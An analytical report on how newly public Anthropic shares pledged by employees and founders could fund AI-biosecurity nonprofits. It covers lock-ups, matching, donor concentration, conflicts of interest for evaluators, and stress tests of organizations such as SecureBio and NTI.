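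Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and most holders then entered a lock-up, during which they can't sell. It lasts 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares during the lock-up. Afterward, companies usually let staff trade only during certain weeks, so an employee who misses one window may wait months for the next.

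Finally, someone has to sell the shares, and the engineer has to choose a nonprofit and recommend a grant. The money could stall longest at this step, because the engineer already has the tax deduction and nobody can require them to decide.

Some employees already have cash. According to Transformer, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, though buyers were reportedly struggling to find willing sellers. Those who sold can give now. A biosecurity group that loses its main funder this winter should probably look for them first, because donors who have to wait until May might be too late.

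### What the pledges are worth

TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which would bring in about $53 billion in matches. That is an average match of 2.3 to one. If a fraction *x* of the pledged shares is matched three to one and the rest one to one, then 3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 2.3, so *x* is about 65%. The average pledge would be almost $9 million per participating employee, but early employees probably pledged most of the total.

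At $95 a share, the combined $76 billion is 800 million shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the total by $800 million. The founders' 80% is about 1.35 billion shares, based on the holdings in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

| Share price | When | Employees' pledges and matches | Founders' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 | Low in late November | $59 billion | $100 billion |
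| $83.00 | Offer price | $66 billion | $112 billion |
| $95.00 | Price used by TechCrunch | $76 billion | $128 billion |
| $114.44 | Morning of December 4 | $92 billion | $155 billion |

The low comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the latest price comes from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). On December 4 the shares reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within seventeen minutes of the market opening. That drop cut the value of the employees' pledges and matches by nearly $8 billion, about 50 times what Coefficient Giving had granted for biosecurity in 2026 by early September.

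The founders' pledges are larger but less certain. Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable" and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders' lock-up is also longer, at up to a year, although they can sell some shares after about 180 days.

Past giving by the very rich is some reason to doubt that AI founders and employees will give away much of their wealth, especially early on. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all at first, partly because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually.

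Anthropic's founders have one less reason than most to delay giving away shares. Founders usually lose votes when they do this, but Sataua explains that each of Anthropic's can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how a special controlling share is voted. Two agreements also permanently give Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the votes of shares held by two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The charities can still profit from those shares.

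### How much could reach biosecurity

The best-known forecast is by Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated in May 2026 that the value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Biosecurity would need only 0.4% of that to match the $150 million that Coefficient Giving had granted by September. But the forecast counts money that people plan to give, and many may give it late or never.

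Such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. An earlier calculation, from when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, came to $90 million a year before matching. It assumed that founders and staff owned 30% of the company, that half of this had vested, and that a fifth of these owners would give away a fifth of their vested shares over four years. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the listing, the same assumptions give $2.25 billion a year, or $5.6 billion if half of the owners gave instead of a fifth.

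Neither forecast estimates how much would go to biosecurity. The annual amount would be the value of the shares multiplied by the fraction that donors pay out each year and by the fraction of those payouts that goes to biosecurity. If the employees' pledges and matches are worth $92 billion, and donors pay out 1% a year and give biosecurity 0.5% of that, the field gets less than $5 million a year. If they pay out 10% and give biosecurity 7%, it gets $644 million a year.

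The 7% is roughly biosecurity's share of 2025 giving by Coefficient Giving and by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which are unusually interested in the subject. The other figures are guesses. The high estimate is 140 times the low one, while Anthropic's highest share price so far is only 1.7 times its lowest. Fundraisers therefore learn much more from finding out what employees want to fund than from following the share price.

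There is limited evidence about which causes these shareholders will fund. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, and people in that movement have long funded biosecurity. But the movement also funds malaria nets and animal welfare, and those employees are a tiny part of the staff. Dario Amodei has written mainly about concentrated wealth when explaining the founders' pledge, which suggests that some of the money will go to economic problems. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will soon donate to a government savings program for children. Anthropic itself has pledged $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and other local causes.

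Some wealth from AI investments may already be reaching biosecurity groups through Jaan Tallinn's grants. But he was rich before Anthropic existed, so his grants don't show what newly rich employees will do.

Less is known about OpenAI's staff. They sold $6.6 billion of shares in a company-arranged sale in 2025, so some of them have had money to give for longer than most of Anthropic's employees. But more than twice as many people from Anthropic registered for the February conference as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. That is weak evidence about generosity, but it suggests biosecurity groups have fewer personal connections at OpenAI than at Anthropic. For now, the OpenAI Foundation is probably a better prospect for these groups than the company's employees.

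### Donors who hold the same shares

Anthropic's employees, founders and Public Benefit Fund all plan to give away Anthropic shares, and the OpenAI Foundation depends on the value of OpenAI, a close competitor. Some longer-standing donors are exposed too. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. A fall in AI share prices could therefore reduce giving by nearly every large donor to AI-biosecurity organizations at once.

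Suppose a group gets 40% of its income from Good Ventures, 20% from Tallinn, 20% from Anthropic employees, 10% from the OpenAI Foundation and 10% from a health foundation. Its concentration index is 0.26, about the same as if it had four equal donors. Counting everyone except the health foundation as one donor raises the index to 0.82. That is too high, because Good Ventures and Tallinn have other assets, but 0.26 is too low.

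AI companies' shares don't always move together. Anthropic's shares fell with other technology stocks in November, but on November 23 they lost 1.4% while the Nasdaq rose about 6%. OpenAI might gain if Anthropic lost customers. The worst case for the field is a general loss of confidence in AI companies.

Most of these donors would still be rich if Anthropic's shares halved from their December 4 price. The employees' pledges and matches would then be worth $46 billion, hundreds of times what private donors spend on biosecurity in a year. But donors can cut back long before they run out of money, as Open Philanthropy did in 2022.

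Donors can reduce this danger by selling early. If the engineer's donor-advised fund sells its 40,000 shares at $114.44, it will have about $4.6 million, which a later crash in the share price won't reduce. However, many Anthropic employees reportedly think the company is worth more than its market price, so they would expect selling early to leave less money for charity.

There is also a serious argument for holding the shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise and biological risks from AI may rise with them, so donors would have the most money when the field most needed it. If AI stalls, there would be less money but perhaps also less danger. This argument works only if share prices and danger rise and fall together. If free models became as capable as Anthropic's, the shares could collapse while many more people gained access to dangerous abilities. An organization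 also can't halve its staff whenever the market falls and rehire them when it recovers. The field needs at least enough cash to cover its basic costs for several years, and donors could keep the rest in shares.

### How far the comparison with FTX holds

Like Bankman-Fried's fortune, the pledged shares are wealth from a young company, and some of it may go to the same causes. But Anthropic is a much stronger business than FTX was. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz calculates that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same period. Thousands of people hold the pledged shares, so no single person's disgrace would end the giving. The shares also trade publicly, so grantees can see their value every day, whereas FTX's grantees had no comparable warning.

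Clawbacks are much less likely too. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts from legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. This is convincing for the employees' own shares, because a gift from an employee takes nothing from the company's creditors. The case is slightly weaker for the matching shares, because they come from Anthropic. But without proof of intent to cheat creditors, a future bankruptcy estate would generally have to show that Anthropic was insolvent when it gave the shares, and with $131 billion on hand, Anthropic is very far from insolvent.

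The comparison still holds for organizations that spend money before they receive it. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz, and if its growth slowed for long, those commitments could push its shares down sharply even without fraud. A nonprofit that had hired ten people because it expected gifts from Anthropic employees would then have to lay them off, as it would have in 2022, though it could keep the money it had already received.

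### Give now or wait

A rough calculation shows why Kaufman favors giving before the new money arrives. Suppose a DNA screening group has $2 million this year and expects $12 million next year. A donor with $300,000 can raise this year's budget by 15% or next year's by 2.5%. If the group uses the early gift to hire a finance director and train two scientists, it can also spend the $12 million better.

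The argument depends on the $12 million arriving. If it doesn't, the group can't pay its new staff, and the donor has no savings left to help. The early gift is safest when it pays for something useful whether or not the $12 million comes. For example, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. It found that many recipients lacked phones, then raised investment to build a phone supply chain. Before hiring anyone, a biosecurity group could similarly negotiate with equipment suppliers or get hospitals' approval to collect samples.

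When to give also depends on how much the AI shares will rise in value. If a dollar given today does twice as much good as a dollar given in three years, waiting is better only if the shares more than double by then. Early gifts might well have this advantage in biosecurity, because a detection network or a stockpile takes years to build and has to be ready before an outbreak. But most employees can't act on this before spring, so for now it applies mainly to small donors and existing foundations.

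In July 2026 Berger said that Coefficient Giving might "grow a lot", in part because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected new donors. The same month it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing expectations of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Spending faster is reasonable, and biosecurity groups are benefiting from it now. But if Good Ventures uses up its money sooner because it expects AI donors to take over, and they don't, the field will lose its old funder earlier than it otherwise would have.

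### Can the field spend it well?

"Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg told Pollard. Garg runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects. Kat Rosqueta of the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy told Transformer that new donors also know little about most problems outside their own work.

Few people are available to advise these shareholders. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and made more than $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million in 2024. The team tripled in size over the year, and Hazell reported that its grants did about as much good per dollar as before. This suggests that the shortage was of people to assess proposals rather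 than of good proposals.

If so, fixing the problem would cost little. At $47 million per investigator, a field that received an extra $300 million a year would need six or seven more investigators. Even at $300,000 each, including overhead, they would cost about $2 million, less than 1% of the grants. Finding them in time would be harder, because a good biosecurity grantmaker has to understand both the science and the hazards of publishing it, and most of the candidates work at the organizations that need the grants.

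The figures come from AI safety, and biosecurity may be able to use large sums more easily. A policy group with six employees can't sensibly spend $50 million next year, but Snyder-Beattie's proposed respirator stockpile and detection network could use hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for equipment. Large donors could support these projects without asking every small group to grow tenfold. The money would still take several years to spend because factories and laboratories have limited capacity.

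### Donors who work for the companies under review

Employees of AI companies may prefer to fund groups that share their employer's view of the risks. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer that gets half its budget from Anthropic's staff could meet that requirement and still risk losing those donations if it published a harsh report.

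Critics expect the same pressure to shape the whole field. According to Transformer, groups calling for a halt to AI development, such as PauseAI, are unlikely to receive much funding, while groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible could receive a lot. In biosecurity, this would favor model evaluations and outbreak detection over campaigns for strict legal limits on AI models. This could happen without anyone intending it, because employees give to people they know and ideas they already find convincing.

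On the other hand, thousands of employees are unlikely to agree about everything, and some joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has strongly criticized effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if they used their money to improve their industry, because they know it better than anyone. Employees may also be willing to fund politics. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had given about $401,000 to four politicians' campaigns, and the company's own political donations also supported at least two of the four.

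The matched shares are less useful for political work, because donor-advised funds can't support candidates and the charities they fund can do only limited lobbying. A campaign for a DNA screening law might therefore have to ask employees for money that is neither matched nor tax-deductible. Giving the campaign $100,000 would cost an employee the full $100,000. The same amount in shares could bring a charity $400,000 at the three-to-one rate, so even an employee who thinks the law matters most may choose the charity.

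Organizations have set different rules for these gifts. METR refuses them, while Epoch AI accepts money even from the companies themselves, according to Transformer. FAR.AI, which leads the European Union's consortium on chemical and biological risks from AI, had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees in March 2026.

Any such rule is hard to enforce because donor-advised funds allow anonymous grants. An evaluator that receives $200,000 through Daffy may not know whether the donor works for a company whose model it is testing. It could refuse anonymous gifts above a certain size, or use them only for work unrelated to model evaluations. A group that stockpiles masks has much less reason to worry because its work doesn't affect the price of AI shares.

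## How exposed AI-biosecurity organizations are

How urgently an AI-biosecurity organization needs new donors depends on what would happen if its largest donor left. Outsiders can estimate this for very few organizations, because US tax filings appear a year or more late, small British companies don't have to publish their income, and university centers don't file their own tax returns.

### Six income profiles

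Cause IQ's *Securebio* and Grantable's *Securebio Inc* reproduce data from SecureBio's tax filings. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives the spending of its biosecurity program. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited* lists the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, under its legal name. Longterm Wiki has a few facts about the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which promotes DNA screening.

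| Organization | Yearly budget | Largest funder's share | Known grants | Reserves | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $2.9 million spent, $4.3 million received | Good Ventures, 33% of income | General support and restricted grants | Total assets $4.9 million, free part unknown | 2023 |
| NTI's biosecurity program | $4.8 million spent | Unknown | Current terms unknown | None known of its own; all of NTI had net assets of $76.4 million | 2025 (net assets 2024) |
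| IBBIS | Unknown; about 10 staff | Unknown | $3 million launch grant from Founders Pledge | Unknown | 2024 |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Unknown | Unknown | $1.1 million in general support, $86,981 for scholars | Unknown | 2024 |
| CLTR | Unknown; 15 staff | Open Philanthropy, probably over half | General support, plus matching | Cash £3.84 million, net assets £272 | 2024 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Unknown | Unknown; about $2.2 million a year from Open Philanthropy | Fellowships, policy and general operations | Unknown | 2025 |

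SecureBio's income in 2023 was fairly diverse. Its concentration index was between 0.20 and 0.24, about what four or five equal donors would produce. Good Ventures was the largest funder, with $1.42 million, while the Aphorism Foundation supplied 27% of income and Founders Pledge 13%. But the Good Ventures money was for three years of research. If only a third of it is counted toward 2023, Good Ventures' share falls to 14% and Aphorism becomes the largest funder.

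More recent shares can't be calculated because the grant records are incomplete. Grantable lists $1.1 million in grants to SecureBio for 2024, including $507,000 from Good Ventures, but Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million in general support that year. SecureBio also received small grants from Open Philanthropy's AI program, including $37,000 to compare AI models with groups of virologists, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio*. Two programs at one foundation may judge a group separately, but funding from both doesn't protect the group if the foundation's donor leaves.

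CLTR had £3.84 million in the bank in November 2024 and £3.93 million in liabilities. The liabilities are probably grants received in advance, which count as owed until CLTR does the work. If so, almost none of the cash was its own. At an assumed £100,000 per employee a year, the cash would last about two and a half years. That protects CLTR well against a funder losing interest, but not against a bankruptcy estate trying to recover unspent grants.

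Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes £4 million in funding for the centre (CLTR) over three years and a promise to match up to £3 million from other donors. If CLTR raises the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy will supply £7 million of the £10 million total, or 70%. Without the match, it would supply £4 million of £7 million, or 57%. The match gives CLTR an incentive to find other donors but also makes it more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

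NTI's biosecurity program is probably the least exposed of the six. Individuals provided 47% of NTI's income in 2025, foundations 31%, companies 19% and governments other than the United States 3%. Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* records 50 grantmakers since 2019. The largest, the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, gave 31% of the recorded money but has no recorded grants after 2022, so NTI has already had to operate without its money. NTI's net assets equaled almost three years of total spending, though donors may have restricted how some of them can be used.

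NTI's biosecurity program may depend on fewer funders than NTI as a whole. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave the program $6 million over three years. If it still paid $2 million a year, that would be about 41% of the program's 2025 spending. NTI's board could cover a gap from reserves, but it would have to choose biology over nuclear work. It may be reluctant to draw on reserves because NTI spent $6.4 million more than it received in 2024.

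IBBIS used to have the same protection. NTI developed it from 2019 and made it independent in February 2024. If its roughly ten staff cost $150,000 each a year, the launch grant would have lasted two years, so IBBIS has presumably needed other money since early 2026.

### Three tests

SecureBio's 2023 accounts are good enough for a rough stress test. Good Ventures shows no sign of leaving, and SecureBio is much larger now, so the test is an illustration rather than a forecast.

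Suppose SecureBio spends $240,000 a month, close to its 2023 average. Half pays for eight employees at $15,000 each, including overhead, and half pays for laboratory work, contractors and other expenses. Good Ventures pays a third of the total, or $80,000, and other donors keep paying $160,000. SecureBio has six months of unrestricted reserves, or $1.44 million.

In the first test, Good Ventures gives three years' notice. It pays the full $80,000 a month in the first year, $60,000 in the second and $40,000 in the third. SecureBio finds no replacement funding.

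In the second case, the main donor goes bankrupt overnight, and its estate demands back the $1.92 million the donor paid over the previous two years. The organization and the estate settle for half after a year. This case wouldn't fit Good Ventures, which has its own assets, but it could happen with a donor whose money came from a failing company.

| Month | Three years' notice | Overnight loss with a clawback |
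|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cuts; reserve $1.44 million | Freeze hiring and give two employees notice; reserve $1.36 million |
| 2 | No cuts | Cut non-staff spending by $30,000 a month; reserve $1.31 million |
| 3 | No cuts | Cut it by another $20,000; reserve $1.28 million |
| 4 | No cuts | The two employees leave; spending now matches income at $160,000 |
| 12 | No cuts; reserve still $1.44 million | Pay the estate $960,000; reserve $320,000 |
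| 24 | No cuts; reserve $1.2 million | Reserve still $320,000, or two months of spending |
| 36 | Last payment; reserve $720,000, enough for nine more months without cuts | Same |

The second organization has to make deep cuts while it still has more than a million dollars in the bank. If it spent normally for a year, it would have $480,000 left and couldn't pay the settlement. If the estate insisted on the full $1.92 million, even the early cuts wouldn't save it.

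Advance notice helps an organization less the more it depends on the departing donor. If Good Ventures paid 80% of the budget and reduced its payments in the same proportions, the reserve would run out in month 33, before the wind-down grants ended. The test also assumes no employees leave early.

The third test is the loss of one program. SecureBio plans to spend its $17.2 million detection grant from the OpenAI Foundation over about a year, or about $1.43 million a month. That is six times the whole organization's average monthly spending in 2023. Suppose the foundation doesn't renew the grant, and that half of the money pays for sequencing and equipment, 40% for staff and 10% for shared costs such as rent and accounting.

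- **Month 9:** SecureBio stops signing contracts that will outlast the grant.
- **Month 10:** It gives the detection staff two months' notice. If it waits until the grant ends, it will owe them about $1.15 million that the grant can't cover.
- **Month 12:** Sequencing falls to whatever other donors will pay for, and sampling stops in the three new cities.
- **Month 13:** The rest of SecureBio has to find up to $143,000 a month for shared costs or cut them.

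The AI team has a separate budget, so it wouldn't have to pay the detection staff's salaries, but it could still lose its accountant. SecureBio hopes the results will show other funders what a larger system would cost and what it could do, but by month 11, when it aims to reach three-day results, it will already have given its staff notice. Three more months of salaries would cost about $1.7 million, a tenth of the grant, and would give other funders time to respond.

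### Who could pay for what

Some kinds of work would find replacement funding much more easily than others.

| Work | Governments | AI developers and their foundations | AI company employees | Health and security foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy advocacy | Unlikely: US awards generally can't pay for lobbying | Doubtful: the laws may bind the developers | Possible: but matched shares can fund only limited lobbying | Possible: some fund treaty work, on small budgets |
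| Model evaluation | Likely: US, British and EU agencies already buy it | Likely: they want to find faults before release | Possible: they know the subject but own shares in the companies | Unlikely: it fits neither health nor security programs well |
| Outbreak detection | Possible: health agencies need it, but budgets are unstable | Likely: the OpenAI Foundation already pays for it | Likely: it can use large sums and has measurable goals | Likely: the same network finds natural diseases |
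| Synthesis screening | Possible: agencies have bought software, but new US rules came without matching money | Possible: it makes dangerous AI advice harder to use | Possible: software is cheap and technical | Possible: it resembles controls on nuclear materials |
| Training | Possible: agencies need specialists | Possible: they hire specialists too | Possible: a modest gift pays for one fellow | Likely: the Andrew Carnegie Foundation already funds a fellowship |

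Customers are a poor alternative to donors for most of this work. SecureBio earned $18,529 from services in 2023, or 0.4% of its income.

Policy work is hard to fund because the organizations with the most money are often the ones it would restrict. Independent criticism has the same problem, so it depends on the few donors that care about the subject and don't mind the embarrassment it may cause.

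NTI shows how a mixed income helps. It takes no US government money, and in 2025 it spent $579,613 on a new program to work with Congress. It also led an American delegation to China for the first in-person meeting of its biosecurity dialogue there since 2018. A US agency or an AI developer would have been an odd sponsor for that meeting, which produced a joint statement calling for mandatory DNA screening.

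Policy work is cheap. A group of six costs perhaps $1.5 million a year, so SecureBio's detection grant would fund one for more than 11 years. But it is hard to find donors willing to fund policy work, and Good Ventures has been unusually willing.

### Growing on one funder's money

Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to expand. Its biosecurity grants have grown fivefold since 2024, and its grants for technical AI safety, security and training are expected to exceed $1 billion this year, up from $168 million. One reason is that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, leaving little time to prepare. The other is that new donors may be coming. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years".

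This is a good argument for spending more now, but doing so can leave organizations more fragile. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, half of it from Coefficient Giving, and has $1 million in reserve. If Coefficient Giving leaves, the reserve lasts a year. Now suppose Coefficient Giving adds $4 million a year and the group triples its spending. Coefficient Giving now supplies 83% of the budget, and if it left, the same reserve would last less than two and a half months.

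A group's exposure depends partly on how it spends the new money. Coefficient Giving wants some grantees to have bigger computing budgets and pay higher salaries. A group can stop renting computers within weeks, but salaries are much harder to reduce, and raising them for everyone also makes its existing work more expensive.

Coefficient Giving doesn't mention reserves or notice in its explanation of the expansion. Money held in reserve can't be used to hire scientists now, which is a reasonable argument for leaving reserves out if the next three years matter most. But if the funder stays, the group can spend the reserve later, and the delay is serious only if the group could have used the money well at once. Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff to assess grants, so at least some of the growth has to wait anyway. In the example, a one-time addition of $1.5 million, or 30% of Coefficient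 Giving's new annual grant of $5 million, would extend the reserve to six months.

### What to do beforehand, and what it costs

**Reserves** help whatever the reason for a funder's exit. For SecureBio as described in the first two tests, three more months of reserves would cost $720,000. SecureBio would need five years to save that much at 5% of its budget a year, so a single grant for reserves would be much more useful. Some donors may see large reserves as a reason to give elsewhere, but the board can reduce this risk by publishing a target and explaining what the money is for.

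**Notice clauses** cost a funder money only if it leaves. A promise to continue payments for 12 months after announcing an exit would cost Good Ventures up to $960,000 in the example. The funder also gives up the freedom to move that money quickly. The clause would be almost worthless if the funder went bankrupt.

Multi-year grants commit a funder before it knows how well the work will go. Open Philanthropy recommended three years of general support for SecureBio in 2024, so that grant probably ends in 2027, the same year as the OpenAI Foundation's one-year grant. Moving one of these end dates by a year would leave SecureBio with fewer large renewals at once, and would cost a funder that intended to renew little more than the interest. Funders could also decide on renewal a year before a grant ends, though they would then have less evidence.

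**Separable programs** can move to another organization if their parent can't keep them. They need separate budgets and clear ownership of data and equipment, and may need a second finance officer, who would cost about $180,000 a year on the salaries assumed above. Full independence costs more. IBBIS, for example, can now raise money without competing with NTI's nuclear programs, but it needs its own board and accounts and can't count on NTI's reserves.

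Two groups could plan a merger before either is desperate, agreeing on which programs they would keep and who would lead. The plan might cost $30,000 in legal advice and staff time. It would be harder to get one director to accept losing the job. The two groups should also have different funders.

**Joint contingency funds** could easily fail if their members share a donor, though they look like the cheapest option. Suppose ten groups each risk losing a donor that pays $80,000 a month. To cover any two of them for six months, the fund needs $960,000, or $96,000 per group. A group insuring itself for six months would need $480,000. But if all ten have the same donor and it leaves, together they lose $800,000 a month, and the fund lasts about five weeks. A fund for AI-biosecurity organizations would therefore need most of its money from donors other than Good Ventures, and enough of it to help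 many groups at once. Covering all ten for six months would take $4.8 million, which those donors could otherwise spend on AI-biosecurity work.
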